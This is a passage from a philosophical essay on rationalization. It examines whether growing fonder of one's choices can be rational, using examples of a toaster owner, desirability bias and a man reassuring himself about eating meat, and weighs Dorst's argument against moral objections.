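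The last condition concerns how people would react if told, "You feel this way only because you chose it." The woman who has resolved to eat more toast can agree and go on enjoying her breakfast. If the bettor agreed, she couldn't stay as confident as before, because she would be admitting that she has no reason for her extra confidence. The test is therefore good at distinguishing changes of preference from changes of belief, but less good at distinguishing rational preferences from irrational ones. People who had taken Bricker's complacency pill would pass it, as they would pass Bruckner's test. A man who is proud of his independent taste might fail it, because he would be dismayed to learn that he loves jazz only because he once bought a ticket to the wrong concert, but there is nothing wrong with his loving jazz.

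### Whether people can like something more without overrating it

The condition about beliefs would exclude most changes of preference if people could come to like things only by overrating them. Part of liking something more does seem to be noticing its merits and ignoring its faults. The student began to like WashU by thinking about his brother and the motorcycle, and presumably thought less about what it lacked.

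Suppose a toaster has four good points and four bad ones, all equally important. In the shop, a woman considers all eight. At home, she tends to think about the four good points and only one of the bad ones, and she enjoys her breakfasts more as a result. Everything she believes about each point may still be true. But if someone asks her how good the toaster is and she goes by what comes to mind, her selective attention will mislead her into putting it 3 points ahead, when its good and bad points cancel out.

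She can avoid this if she remembers the faults when something depends on them. If a friend is thinking of buying the same toaster, she can recall that the cord is too short and that crumbs get everywhere. People often do this with old cars, which they love but would never recommend. Looking for merits can also teach people something. Someone who listens to a difficult piece of music hoping to like it may hear things an impatient listener would miss.

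Other evidence suggests that it is hard to keep desires from affecting beliefs. *Not by desire alone* discusses the "desirability bias", in which people think an outcome is more likely because they want it. Researchers have found this bias even when they randomly assigned which outcome people would want, and even when they offered up to $50 for accuracy. So someone who at first only likes her toaster more may come to expect it to last longer than it will. If Brownstein is right that thoughts strengthen one another when they fit together, that expectation may then make her like the toaster even more.

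A new preference doesn't necessarily involve a serious error. The experiments on desirability bias concern uncertain outcomes, whereas the woman can see every morning how well her toaster works. But it is hard to tell how often people distinguish the two, because some experiments, including Brehm's, use a single rating that covers both.

### What the restriction to preferences leaves out

Dorst's restricted claim is a good answer to anyone who thinks it is irrational in itself to grow fonder of what one has chosen, but not to people who object to false excuses like Alice's, because Dorst concedes that they may be right.

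The restriction also makes some of Dorst's evidence less useful to him. As an example of rationalization, he mentions findings that people prefer information that supports a decision they have made to information against it, especially when they can't reverse the decision. This is close to what the clever arguer does. Dorst says that rationalization is "usually epistemically above-board", but if people usually come to like what they chose by reading only the good reviews, far fewer cases would be above-board. His argument shows that people *can* change their preferences without deceiving themselves, but not how often they do.

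Restricting the claim to preferences also excludes some changes of belief that may be rational, like those Dorst defended with the example of Charlie. The restricted claim still covers some changes that critics would find objectionable. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching resource, describes a man called Paul who feels uneasy about eating meat and might reassure himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals. If he has no evidence for this, he is deceiving himself. He could avoid the self-deception by coming to care less about animals, just as Alice could stop caring what Bob wants. Both would then have changed only their preferences, and might be happier for it, but the animals and Bob would be no better off.

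Dorst could answer that any remaining objection to Paul and Alice is moral, and that he was only defending their rationality. This is a fair reply, but someone who dislikes rationalization because it lets people stop feeling bad about how they treat others could accept everything Dorst says and still object to it for the same reason.
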